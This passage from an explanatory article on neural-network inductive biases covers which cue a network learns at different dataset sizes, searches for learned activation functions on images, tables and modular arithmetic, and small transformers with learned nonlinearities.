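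They then trained networks on all the cues together and found the dataset size at which the main cue changed. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in absolute terms. However, the networks changed cues gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This is good evidence that we can predict which cue a network will use from how quickly it learns each cue alone. It does not explain why one cue is easier to learn than another, because each cue's difficulty is measured by training the same kind of network. The theory could include architecture through its effect on that difficulty. If a multiplier makes digits easier to learn relative to colour, the network should switch from colour to digits with less data.

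The theory suggests another test of the 2020 results. The noisy linear feature leaves 0.1 bits per label unexplained, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples that Shah and colleagues used. Ignoring the seven-band features therefore gives the shorter description only if learning them takes at least 4,000 more bits than learning the linear one. A large enough training set should make the networks switch to the seven-band features. If so, the matching rule matters most when there is too little data for the better rule to give the shorter description.

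### Learning the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues searched for the best activation function for each task instead of choosing from a list. They represented the function as a chain of straight segments through about 50 points, which can form almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then moved the points to reduce the error on held-out examples. Each round started with new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would not become specialised to one network. Finally, they froze the function and trained new networks with it in the normal way.

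The search selects for generalisation, not complexity. Teney and colleagues measured complexity only afterwards, by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

| Task | Learned activation compared with ReLU |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (four datasets) | Almost the same accuracy |
| Predicting the class number from the same images | Clearly more accurate |
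| Tables of data (16 datasets) | Closed the gap to decision trees |
| Addition modulo 27 | Learned about 10 times faster |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, one shared activation | 61.5% average accuracy, against 19.9% |

Searching for a better activation function brought a slight improvement on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but none on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The search ended with a function almost identical to GELU when it started from ReLU, and with a wavelet that worked about as well when it started from zero. ReLU and GELU are therefore close to one good solution for these images, and the wavelet is another.

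The results changed when the network had to output the class number itself, such as 7 for an image of a seven, instead of a separate score for each class. The images were the same, but all the networks became less accurate, and the learned activations now had a clear advantage. More complex networks were also more accurate, which was not the case for classification. The complexity of a task therefore depends on how the answers are encoded as well as on the images.

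The tabular datasets are the best evidence for the matching rule on real data. In a table, a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly. The most accurate networks had low complexity on some datasets, where ReLU did quite well, and higher complexity on others, where the learned activations helped more. A tanh network with a tuned multiplier also closed the gap to decision trees. But when the networks predicted class numbers on SVHN, ReLU and learned activations reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so complexity was not the only factor.

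Teney and colleagues also returned to images that combine a digit with a photograph, similar to those from 2020. When only the photograph indicated the class, a ReLU network did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely on them more, but with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search for this activation function had access to held-out examples in which only the photograph indicated the class, which were not available to the networks in the 2020 study.

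The tenfold gain on addition modulo 27 concerns "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises. For modular addition, the search found activation functions that resembled sine waves, with a frequency that depended on the version of the task. Learned activations largely removed the delay, which supports the view that grokking comes from a mismatch between the task and the network's bias. However, some of these networks lost accuracy with further training, whereas ReLU networks that had generalised did not.

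### Transformers with learned nonlinearities

The 2025 experiments used multilayer perceptrons. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to small transformers like GPT-2. In the first stage, they replaced the GELU and softmax functions with adjustable curves. They trained the weights on most of the data and the curves on a held-out part, with several networks sharing the same curves. In the second stage, they froze the curves and trained a new transformer from scratch on the same dataset or a different one.

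On four-digit addition and on nested arithmetic modulo 7, the modified transformers learned two to three times faster than standard ones. On some tasks, their results also depended much less on the random starting weights. But few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the modified transformers did worse than standard ones. The gains that did carry over were mostly between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order.

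The gains on language were smaller but transferred better. The table shows the percentage-point change in next-token accuracy on simple children's stories.

| Layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.4 |

The advantage shrank as training went on. Nearly all of it came from replacing GELU, while replacing softmax made no difference or made the results worse. Curves optimised for one collection of text or code worked about as well on the others. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their models were tiny and that the differences may vanish with more data. The main comparisons also measured speed and accuracy instead of complexity, so they do not show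 that the arithmetic tasks needed a more complex prior.

### Whether one bias can suit all data

Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that a flexible model with a simplicity bias can suit a very wide range of problems, because real data tend to be simple. The later results are compatible with this being true on average. But ReLU did clearly worse on several of the tabular datasets, which come from real applications, so the bias of standard networks is not close to the best for every task.

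A bias can still suit a whole family of tasks. In the 2025 experiments with 22 algorithmic tasks, activation functions optimised for a single task had an average accuracy of 54.0% across all 22, while the function optimised for all the tasks together averaged 61.5%. The 2026 study optimised each transformer for a single dataset, so the poor transfer it found does not rule out a design that suits both language and arithmetic.

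How to interpret the arithmetic results also depends on the definition of "simple". Like parity, modular addition has low Kolmogorov complexity, so a learner that favoured short programs should find it easy. ReLU networks fail at it because they favour low frequencies. Their failure is evidence against using a low-frequency bias for all data, but not against a general preference for short descriptions.
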